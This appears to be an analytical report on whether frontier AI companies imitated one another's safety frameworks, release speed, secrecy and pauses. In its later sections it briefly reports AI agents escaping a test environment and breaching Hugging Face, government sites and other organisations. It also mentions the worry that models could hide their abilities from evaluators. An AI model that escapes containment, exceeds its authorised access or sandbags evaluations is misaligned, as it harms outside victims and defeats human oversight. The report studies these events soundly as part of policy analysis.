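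The British request alone was probably not enough to produce a full framework. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as the six companies that answered in October 2023, and a later ministerial statement to Parliament adds the start-up Inflection. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta described their existing practices but did not publish full frameworks until early 2025, even though they had received the same request as OpenAI and could read the same Anthropic policy.

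OpenAI differed from the other developers in that it competed with Anthropic more directly, hired from the same small group of safety researchers and had already worked with METR. Its quick response could therefore reflect imitation of Anthropic or METR's influence. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that the published framework acknowledges other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic was the only major developer with one at the time. OpenAI would probably have published something similar eventually. Anthropic's example may well have led it to publish sooner, and it made a vague or non-binding document look worse by comparison.

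The Seoul summit is a simpler explanation for the timing of Google DeepMind's framework than a delayed reaction to Anthropic. Google DeepMind published the framework four days before the summit opened, and its parent company promised at the summit to have one. It may still have borrowed from Anthropic when it wrote the text.

The Seoul promise explains most of the later frameworks. *The current state of RSPs*, written more than a year after Anthropic's policy, found that three developers had a roughly similar policy and that several others had committed to publish one by February. Many of the missing frameworks appeared around that deadline, including those from Meta, Cohere and G42. These companies have little in common as competitors of Anthropic, but all had signed the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and neither is on METR's list, but Chinese companies are only a rough control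 group.

Anthropic may still have influenced the later adopters through the Seoul commitments. Governments could more easily ask for frameworks because two leading developers already had them, and OpenAI welcomed the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". Developers that published frameworks to keep this promise were not imitating Anthropic, but the promise might have been weaker, or never made, without the earlier frameworks. Complying with recent laws that require frameworks is not imitation either, though those laws might also have been weaker or never passed without the early examples. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework to explain how it complies with such laws in California and the European Union.

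On this evidence, Anthropic's example probably affected when OpenAI published its framework and how specific it was. There is much less reason to think the example would have led ten more companies to follow without METR and the summits. Drafts, emails or testimony from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could change this judgement in either direction.

### Did companies do what they had promised?

A company can adopt a policy on paper without changing its day-to-day practice. Sociologists call this decoupling. It is a particular risk when a firm copies a policy to look respectable, because outsiders can see the document much more easily than what staff do with it.

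Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easy to check, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. Twenty companies signed, but METR had found only twelve frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight signatories had not published one that METR counted. Three of the twelve frameworks (Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's) contain no capability thresholds, although signatories had also promised to set limits on severe risks.

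Anthropic kept its most important early promise to strengthen its safeguards. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. These protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these protections and to treat them as launch requirements.

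Anthropic only partly kept another promise. In 2023 it committed to define the abilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests for them, before it trained any ASL-3 model. Its 2025 policy included a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described its higher levels as "largely undefined". By then it had also dropped the promise to define each level ahead of time.

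OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, strengthened their safeguards in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, none of the three developers could rule out that its new models might help someone create a biological weapon. All three reported adding tighter security, controls on release and real-time monitoring. This is some of the best evidence against decoupling, because these measures cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, but it rests on the companies' own reports.

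Anthropic cites the spread of classifiers as another sign of its influence, saying that some companies have adopted ones "in a similar vein" to its own. Anthropic did act first, but earlier in 2025, before Anthropic activated its protections, OpenAI had warned that one of its systems was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and their frameworks called for a response. Other developers may therefore have learned from Anthropic that classifiers work and copied the technique, even if they decided independently that they needed protection.

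Stronger safeguards may still be inadequate. Bengio and colleagues report that, with ten attempts, sophisticated attackers could still get past AI models' safeguards about half the time. That figure covers safeguards in general, and the classifiers for biological weapons may do better.

Even a developer that wants to follow its safety framework may not know what the framework requires. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear points at which it could show other companies and governments that something had changed. However, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a retrospective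 by an early supporter, concludes that nobody knows how to write a policy that reliably avoids being either far too strict or very weak.

### When everyone misses the same danger

Similar frameworks are easier for outsiders to compare. They also let staff move between companies without learning a new system, and let legislators build on rules that several developers have already tried. METR hoped for this kind of comparison and criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used the word "exportable" to describe the kind of risk governance Anthropic wanted.

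But companies can also copy each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three developers has a 20% chance of overlooking some serious risk. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.8%. If two of them just adopt the third's list of risks, the chance is 20%. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they borrow from each other but also do their own research.

Similar lists can also give false reassurance. A company that sees the same three main dangers in eleven other frameworks may conclude that eleven expert teams independently decided those were the ones that matter. If most of the teams began with METR's proposal or an earlier framework, the list reflects far fewer independent judgements, as in an information cascade.

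The frameworks concentrate on a few dangers. METR finds that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common. Fewer companies cover large-scale manipulation or AI systems that deceive their developers. Companies have not always changed their lists in the same direction. OpenAI named persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023 but no longer tracks it in its 2025 framework, while Google DeepMind's latest version includes harmful manipulation. This disagreement is useful because if one company is wrong to leave out a danger, the other may still be watching for it.

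The tests may be a more serious shared weakness. Most of the frameworks depend on a developer finding a dangerous ability before it does harm, but only seven of the twelve companies say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced model might understand that it was being tested and hide what it could do. If developers use similar tests, or the same outside evaluators, a model that can hide its abilities from one developer may also be able to hide them from the others.

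Developers may also share the same exception to their safety commitments. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while others rushed ahead, so it advised companies to leave some flexibility. A developer might continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, provided that it openly admitted its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Each exception is reasonable for a single company, but if every leading developer may loosen its safeguards when a rival does, one company's decision could release all the others from their promises.

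## Did developers follow one another in releasing sooner, disclosing less and weakening commitments?

There is strong evidence that Google sped up its AI products because OpenAI released ChatGPT. There is weaker evidence that developers copied each other in withholding information or weakening their safety commitments. In some of those cases, a developer was responding to its rivals in general rather than imitating one of them. A developer is following a visible leader if it shortens its safety tests because OpenAI has just launched a chatbot, but not if it shortens them because any of five competitors might release first, since it would then do the same whichever of them was ahead.

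### Google's "code red"

Google already had most of what it needed to make a product like ChatGPT. Its researchers published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based, in 2017, and in August 2022 it let some consumers try a limited version of its own chatbot, LaMDA. In the same month Meta released Blenderbot, a chatbot that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later called boring "because it was made safe". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports his remark and the view of Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. A sudden technical advance therefore does not explain what Google did next.

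OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days. Less than two weeks later, a council of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI projects, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald republished. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" and invited the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. The press had reported the alarm by 22 December (SiliconANGLE, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot*, 2022). By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. According to The Decoder, which cites Bloomberg, the code red meant adding generative AI, within months, to all major Google services with more than a billion users. On 6 February, Google announced its chatbot Bard, and Fortune (2023) described the announcement as a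 response to ChatGPT.

Google also accepted more risk. Its January plans prioritized accuracy and safety in the search chatbot, but for other products Google would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its safety reviews. In March, two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google launched it anyway. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a blog post that reproduces part of an April 2023 New York Times report, describes their attempt.

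Google had other reasons to hurry, but they don't explain why it upended its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Technology shares were falling, Google was cutting 12,000 jobs, and some of its best researchers had left for start-ups. ChatGPT did not give Google the idea of a public chatbot, because Google was already working on some of these products. According to Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, it had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. But a company that brings a release forward because of a competitor is still imitating the competitor's timing.

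The details of Bard's launch are weak evidence of imitation. Google called Bard "experimental", much as other companies called their chatbots previews, but software companies have used such labels for decades. A more useful comparison is with You.com and Perplexity, start-ups that had much less reputation to lose than Google and were already offering search engines with chatbots by January 2023. Google's conduct changed most because it had been holding back and because ChatGPT threatened its main business.

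Google seems to have been both learning from OpenAI and trying to keep up with it. Its employees had proposed adding a chatbot to search for years, but the company worried about bad publicity, legal liability and losing space for advertisements. The response to ChatGPT showed that the public would forgive a chatbot's errors, at least when it came from a start-up. One Google employee told the Washington Post that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team whom the company had fired, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation and now had one. Her explanation fits the dispute over Bard better than learning does, because Google went ahead even though its own reviewers still thought the product was unsafe.

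### Microsoft's bet on being first

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, about six weeks before Google released Bard to the public. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor, so it was using OpenAI's technology rather than trying to match it. It had also been worried about falling behind since at least 2019, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). In about May 2022, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. ChatGPT appeared six months later, so Microsoft was planning a chatbot before it could have seen how the public would react to ChatGPT.

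ChatGPT's success seems to have made Microsoft more willing to take risks. The New York Times concluded this about both Microsoft and Google from internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

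Schillace's argument would apply no matter which company Microsoft was racing against, and it does not depend on OpenAI or Google having made a wise decision about safety. It is also doubtful, since Google, whose dominance in search Microsoft was trying to break, was not the first search engine.

Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors. Fortune (2023) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said the company expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to improve its models. OpenAI took a similar view of public testing. This may be the OpenAI practice that Microsoft came closest to adopting, but a company that wants to release an unfinished product could easily arrive at the same justification independently.

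### Keeping technical details secret

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It had disclosed much more in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns) and its mix of training data.

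Any company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, whether or not OpenAI does. But rivals could have learned the safety reason from OpenAI, if they found it convincing. Competition can also spread secrecy, because a company that keeps publishing while its rivals stop helps them and gets nothing in return.

Google disclosed less about its language models in 2023, but it seems to have been reacting to the success of OpenAI's chatbot rather than copying OpenAI's secrecy. In April 2022 Google disclosed that PaLM had 540 billion parameters. It withheld the size of PaLM 2 from its report on that model in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report. But according to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff in February 2023, a month before the GPT-4 report, to hold back research papers until Google had turned the work into products.

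Other companies kept publishing more. Meta's paper on Llama 2 in July 2023 gave the models' sizes and the amount of training data, though not the specific sources. DeepSeek gave the size and training cost of its V3 model in December 2024. Both companies let outsiders download their models, which reveals the models' sizes. Secrecy was most common among companies that sold access to their models without letting outsiders download them, so a shared commercial interest explains the pattern at least as well as imitation does.

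The secrecy has continued. Anthropic's February 2026 policy allows outside reviewers to publish criticism of its safety work but not proprietary details "such as model architecture, cost, or size".

### Late and missing safety documents

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing how they tested it for dangers and what they found. In 2025 several of these documents were late or missing. OpenAI released a research tool called deep research to some paying subscribers on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, describing the release as experimental, and published a short model card on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August.

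OpenAI's first delay came before Google's and was almost exactly as long, but this is weak evidence that Google copied it. All the companies were also releasing models faster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning, where models work through a problem before answering, let the company improve its models more often and with less new training. Its safety tests therefore had to keep up with more frequent releases. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

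Still, the faster pace did not force anyone to publish late. Anthropic faced the same competition, and it published system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May the same day it released each model. Other developers could have done the same, or held their models until the documents were ready.

The exceptions that companies claimed may spread more easily than the delays. The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to continue publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier, or when an experimental release becomes a full one, can leave out a safety document without openly breaking a promise. A rival can then do the same without having to admit that it has lowered its standards.

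By late 2026, publishing safety information was no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish information about a new frontier model when they release it, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Anthropic still produces system cards, and in 2026 it began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. It must publish one every three to six months and include models it uses only internally if they could pose significant additional risks.

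In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic. They also note that the information in the Risk Reports is broadly what companies are expected to provide under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. If other developers start publishing similar documents, the law would therefore be a more likely explanation than Anthropic's example. The new documents still rely mostly on what developers say about themselves.

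### Clauses about careless competitors

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could "significantly increase the baseline risk" of severe harm and limit how much its own safeguards could help. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

Anthropic had included a similar clause in its own policy six months earlier. The table shows how the two companies' policies changed.

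| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | The exception is for emergencies only |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | When another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To invest significantly in persuading the US government to act |
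| OpenAI, April 2025 | When another developer has developed or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | To confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than that developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed, because the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry | To keep its existing protections, publish Risk Reports and delay models in certain circumstances |

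OpenAI had certainly read Anthropic's October 2024 policy. It says in footnotes to its framework that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. These footnotes are better evidence of borrowing than anything in OpenAI's first framework, and they show OpenAI borrowing cautious practices. They do not mention the clause about competitors. OpenAI may have taken that idea from Anthropic as well, but METR had recommended a similar exception to all developers in 2023, and OpenAI's conditions differ from Anthropic's.

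OpenAI's conditions would limit a race to the bottom but not prevent one. Suppose that OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop only 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer had the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its level. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that is easier to argue once a rival has made the world more dangerous.

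Competitors can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, considers the risk already coming from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The clause's conditions, including the public announcement, apply when OpenAI formally changes the level of safeguards it requires. Outsiders might find a small shift in the committee's judgement much harder to notice.

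### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but protecting its models from theft by a hostile state is now only a recommendation for the industry.

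Anthropic mainly argued that one developer cannot make AI safe by pausing alone. If others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic added that tests of dangerous abilities had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that governments were putting competitiveness and growth first, and that it might be impossible for one company to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that found the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible".

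Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher danger threshold, because the company would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The policy could therefore have made Anthropic's models look safer than they were.

Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to change its policy. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, a Bloomberg report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and that Anthropic had recently been valued at $380 billion. On the day the new policy came out, the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to let the military use its technology. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out as a cause than this dispute, which is unlikely to have caused the change because Holden Karnofsky,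 who led work on the new policy, had been pushing for it for about a year.

The new policy looks more like a response to competition in general than imitation of a particular rival. Anthropic described what it expected careless developers to do and did not present any company as an example to follow. OpenAI, its closest rival, would have been the most obvious company to imitate, but Anthropic was removing a kind of promise that OpenAI still had in its framework. OpenAI had committed to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities, the framework's highest danger level, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

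Anthropic promised to follow its competitors in some circumstances. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more to introduce, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It made two stronger promises about models that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay its own model until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

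A single careless competitor could release Anthropic from the last of these promises, because it applies only if every relevant competitor is being careful. Suppose there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety. The chance that all four can do so is only about 41%. Otherwise, this promise would not require Anthropic to delay, even if three of the four were careful.

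### What other companies did next

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially promises to pause, without becoming more open in return. They also thought many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This probably overstates Anthropic's influence, since METR and the Seoul summit explain many of the frameworks at least as well. But a company could use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse even if it hadn't copied the first one.

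On balance, they still thought dropping the promise was the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception for careless competitors, but this would have given it a reason to claim that its own model added little danger. The third option, which it chose, was to admit that it did not expect to keep the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

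Their argument is persuasive if the old promise had little effect. But as Williams and Freund acknowledge, a promise that a company would probably break can still be useful, because breaking it would attract attention. A company would probably cause more alarm by openly abandoning a promise to pause than by publishing a Risk Report that describes the danger as too high but justifies a release anyway. The change also made some people trust Anthropic's other commitments less.

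Anthropic has since made several smaller changes to the policy. In April 2026, it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it says was already true. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

The best-documented changes at OpenAI since February have explanations other than imitation. OpenAI dropped persuasion risks from its main framework in 2025. It says the governance framework it later wrote to comply with new laws covers harmful manipulation, a similar danger. Regulation, rather than competition, seems to have brought the subject back into OpenAI's written policy, at least for the purposes of the law.

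OpenAI's larger change began in August 2026, almost six months after Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI also paused some of its work. In April 2025, it had said that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had reasons for a rewrite that did not depend on Anthropic's change.

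This does not rule out the kind of imitation that Williams and Freund feared, at OpenAI or elsewhere. To find it at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, researchers would have to compare each company's framework before and after February 2026 for signs of Anthropic's influence. The most relevant part of OpenAI's framework is its rule that the company will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the rewritten framework specifies those safeguards, OpenAI will be doing what it promised in 2025. It would be much better evidence of imitation if OpenAI dropped the rule and argued, as Anthropic did, that stopping alone only helps less careful rivals.

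## Do rivals follow when a leading developer slows down or restricts a model?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse, and the full model in November.

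Some developers followed OpenAI's example. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the size of the GPT-2 model then available. There was no other reason to choose that exact size, so this was probably imitation. Connor Leahy, a student who had tried to rebuild the full GPT-2, decided not to publish his version after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others.

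Larger companies mostly did not withhold their models. Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019. In October, Google released T5, whose largest version had 11 billion parameters, although Google designed it more for tasks such as translation and summarising than for free writing. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own version of the full GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A developer that withholds a model alone can delay misuse only until someone else releases a comparable one.

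### Three restricted models in 2026

By 2026 developers had a more specific reason to restrict their models. Cybersecurity experts feared that attackers would use the newest ones to break into banks, hospitals and government systems, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian article based on AFP reporting. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, to a small number of organisations it trusted. In September OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra but, Axios reported, gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. On 30 September Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and offered it first to the US government, planning to collect feedback from testers before opening the model to the public.

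Anthropic went first, which is consistent with imitation, but the three restrictions have little in common. Anthropic restricted a whole model, OpenAI restricted some of a model's functions, and Google gave a government early access. All three companies' models had become good at finding software flaws, and giving defenders a head start is an obvious response. OpenAI's own framework also required stronger safeguards at Astra's level of hacking ability.

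A likely common cause of Google's timing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies had signed the day before. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that introducing such advanced abilities safely takes a gradual approach. The news report compares Google's decision with Anthropic's, but Google doesn't make that comparison in the explanation quoted there.

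Anthropic's example may still have made it easier for Google to restrict Gemini 4 Argon. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it risked losing customers to a rival that sold an equally capable model without limits. By the time Google acted, its two closest American rivals had already restricted their models, so restricting its own put it at less of a disadvantage. If this mattered to Google, it was matching its rivals' caution, much as it had tried to keep up with OpenAI's pace after ChatGPT.

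### A summer of accidents and pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR, which later helped investigate, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Other incidents came to light over the following weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work.

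| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests dating back to April |
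| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited access to the internet, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents acted in unexpected ways on government websites during the summer, and the new pause becomes public |
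| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

Anthropic halted its external evaluations 26 days before OpenAI announced a pause, so it was not following a public example. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first halt to July. If that is right, the two companies may have stopped work within days of each other, and it is unclear which stopped first.

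Which company stopped first may not matter much, because the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same reason to stop. Anthropic halted the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents had escaped, so it seems to have learned from OpenAI's accident rather than copied its practice.

Disclosure is a more plausible case of companies influencing one another. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, since the victim had already reported it. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, a day before the press covered them, apparently without pressure from a victim or a journalist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar disclosures after the Hugging Face attack. Companies may have felt freer to disclose incidents once a rival had done so. Peer pressure seems to encourage companies to correct their accounts voluntarily in a similar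 way. But companies had also just seen that a victim might report an incident first, which is a reason to disclose early whatever rivals do.

OpenAI's disclosures in September were less prompt, as they concerned incidents from the summer. One of the more serious claims came from Transluce, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. Condon reported that OpenAI had not confirmed this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

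The September pause also shows that announcements can lag days behind decisions. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to stop training hours after its disclosure on 25 September. But ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that account, the pause began on 20 September and was nearly half over when the public heard about it.

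There is no sign that any company stopped in response to OpenAI's pause. Rivals had little chance to match it, since they learned of it six days before it ended, and OpenAI did not announce the end for another three weeks. They also had less reason to match it, because OpenAI used the time to repair its own security, cut off internet access and have teams of agents try to break out again. A rival without the same faults could keep training and still consider itself careful.

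### The promise of 12 September

The clearest case of one developer following another's cautious example began at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on Saturday 12 September and took two and a half hours. It started when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop, so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage.

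Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the developer followed its own safety practices. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

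*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the day's responses. At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m., Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details needed work.

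Only Altman promised to act. According to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*, he called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same". This is unusually good evidence of imitation because Altman responded on the same day, used Amodei's own term for the access and credited a competitor. A promise takes only minutes to make, so the same-day timing is consistent with copying.

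The evidence that Altman followed Anthropic is weaker for his agreement to slow down. He said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and the company had already paused some of its training. In an interview recorded the day before the essay appeared, he had said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public that year. He may therefore have come to favor slowing down on his own and taken only the specific commitment from Anthropic.

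All the companies also faced the same pressure. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon had said he had left Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that visible restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms others would set. This pressure could explain why several chief executives spoke up that week, but not why Altman chose embedded evaluators.

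Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that these talks began before that week and grew out of a July essay by Hassabis. He had proposed a body similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, so Google DeepMind was the visible leader on standards bodies. The talks make it less surprising that OpenAI welcomed outside scrutiny, but testing finished models is quite different from placing evaluators inside a company to watch how it trains its models.

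Companies that competed less directly with Anthropic were less receptive. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone. Berkowitz found no similar shift in China. This pattern fits the idea that close rivals imitate each other, but Chinese developers also did not have to worry about Congress or an American election.

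Meta, a close rival, did not follow. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

Even Musk's agreement was limited. He added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities would restrict releases without slowing development. Musk also had a different plan for outside scrutiny, in which leading American and Chinese developers would test each other's models.

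### Why matching is easier than agreeing

Developers can copy each other's caution more easily than they can agree to be cautious together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract to train fewer models next year, a regulator might treat it much like a deal between two steelmakers to cut production, even if both companies wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

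*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreed pauses among the forms of cooperation that could make AI safer. Felstead's main legal concerns include exchanges of commercially sensitive information and limits on output. He argues that even the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperating, whether or not they would lose. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

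A company that independently decides to match a rival's public step has not made an agreement with that rival. Altman could therefore promise embedded evaluators without consulting Anthropic, and evaluators alone do not limit what either company produces. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports Altman's view that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point when he effectively dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

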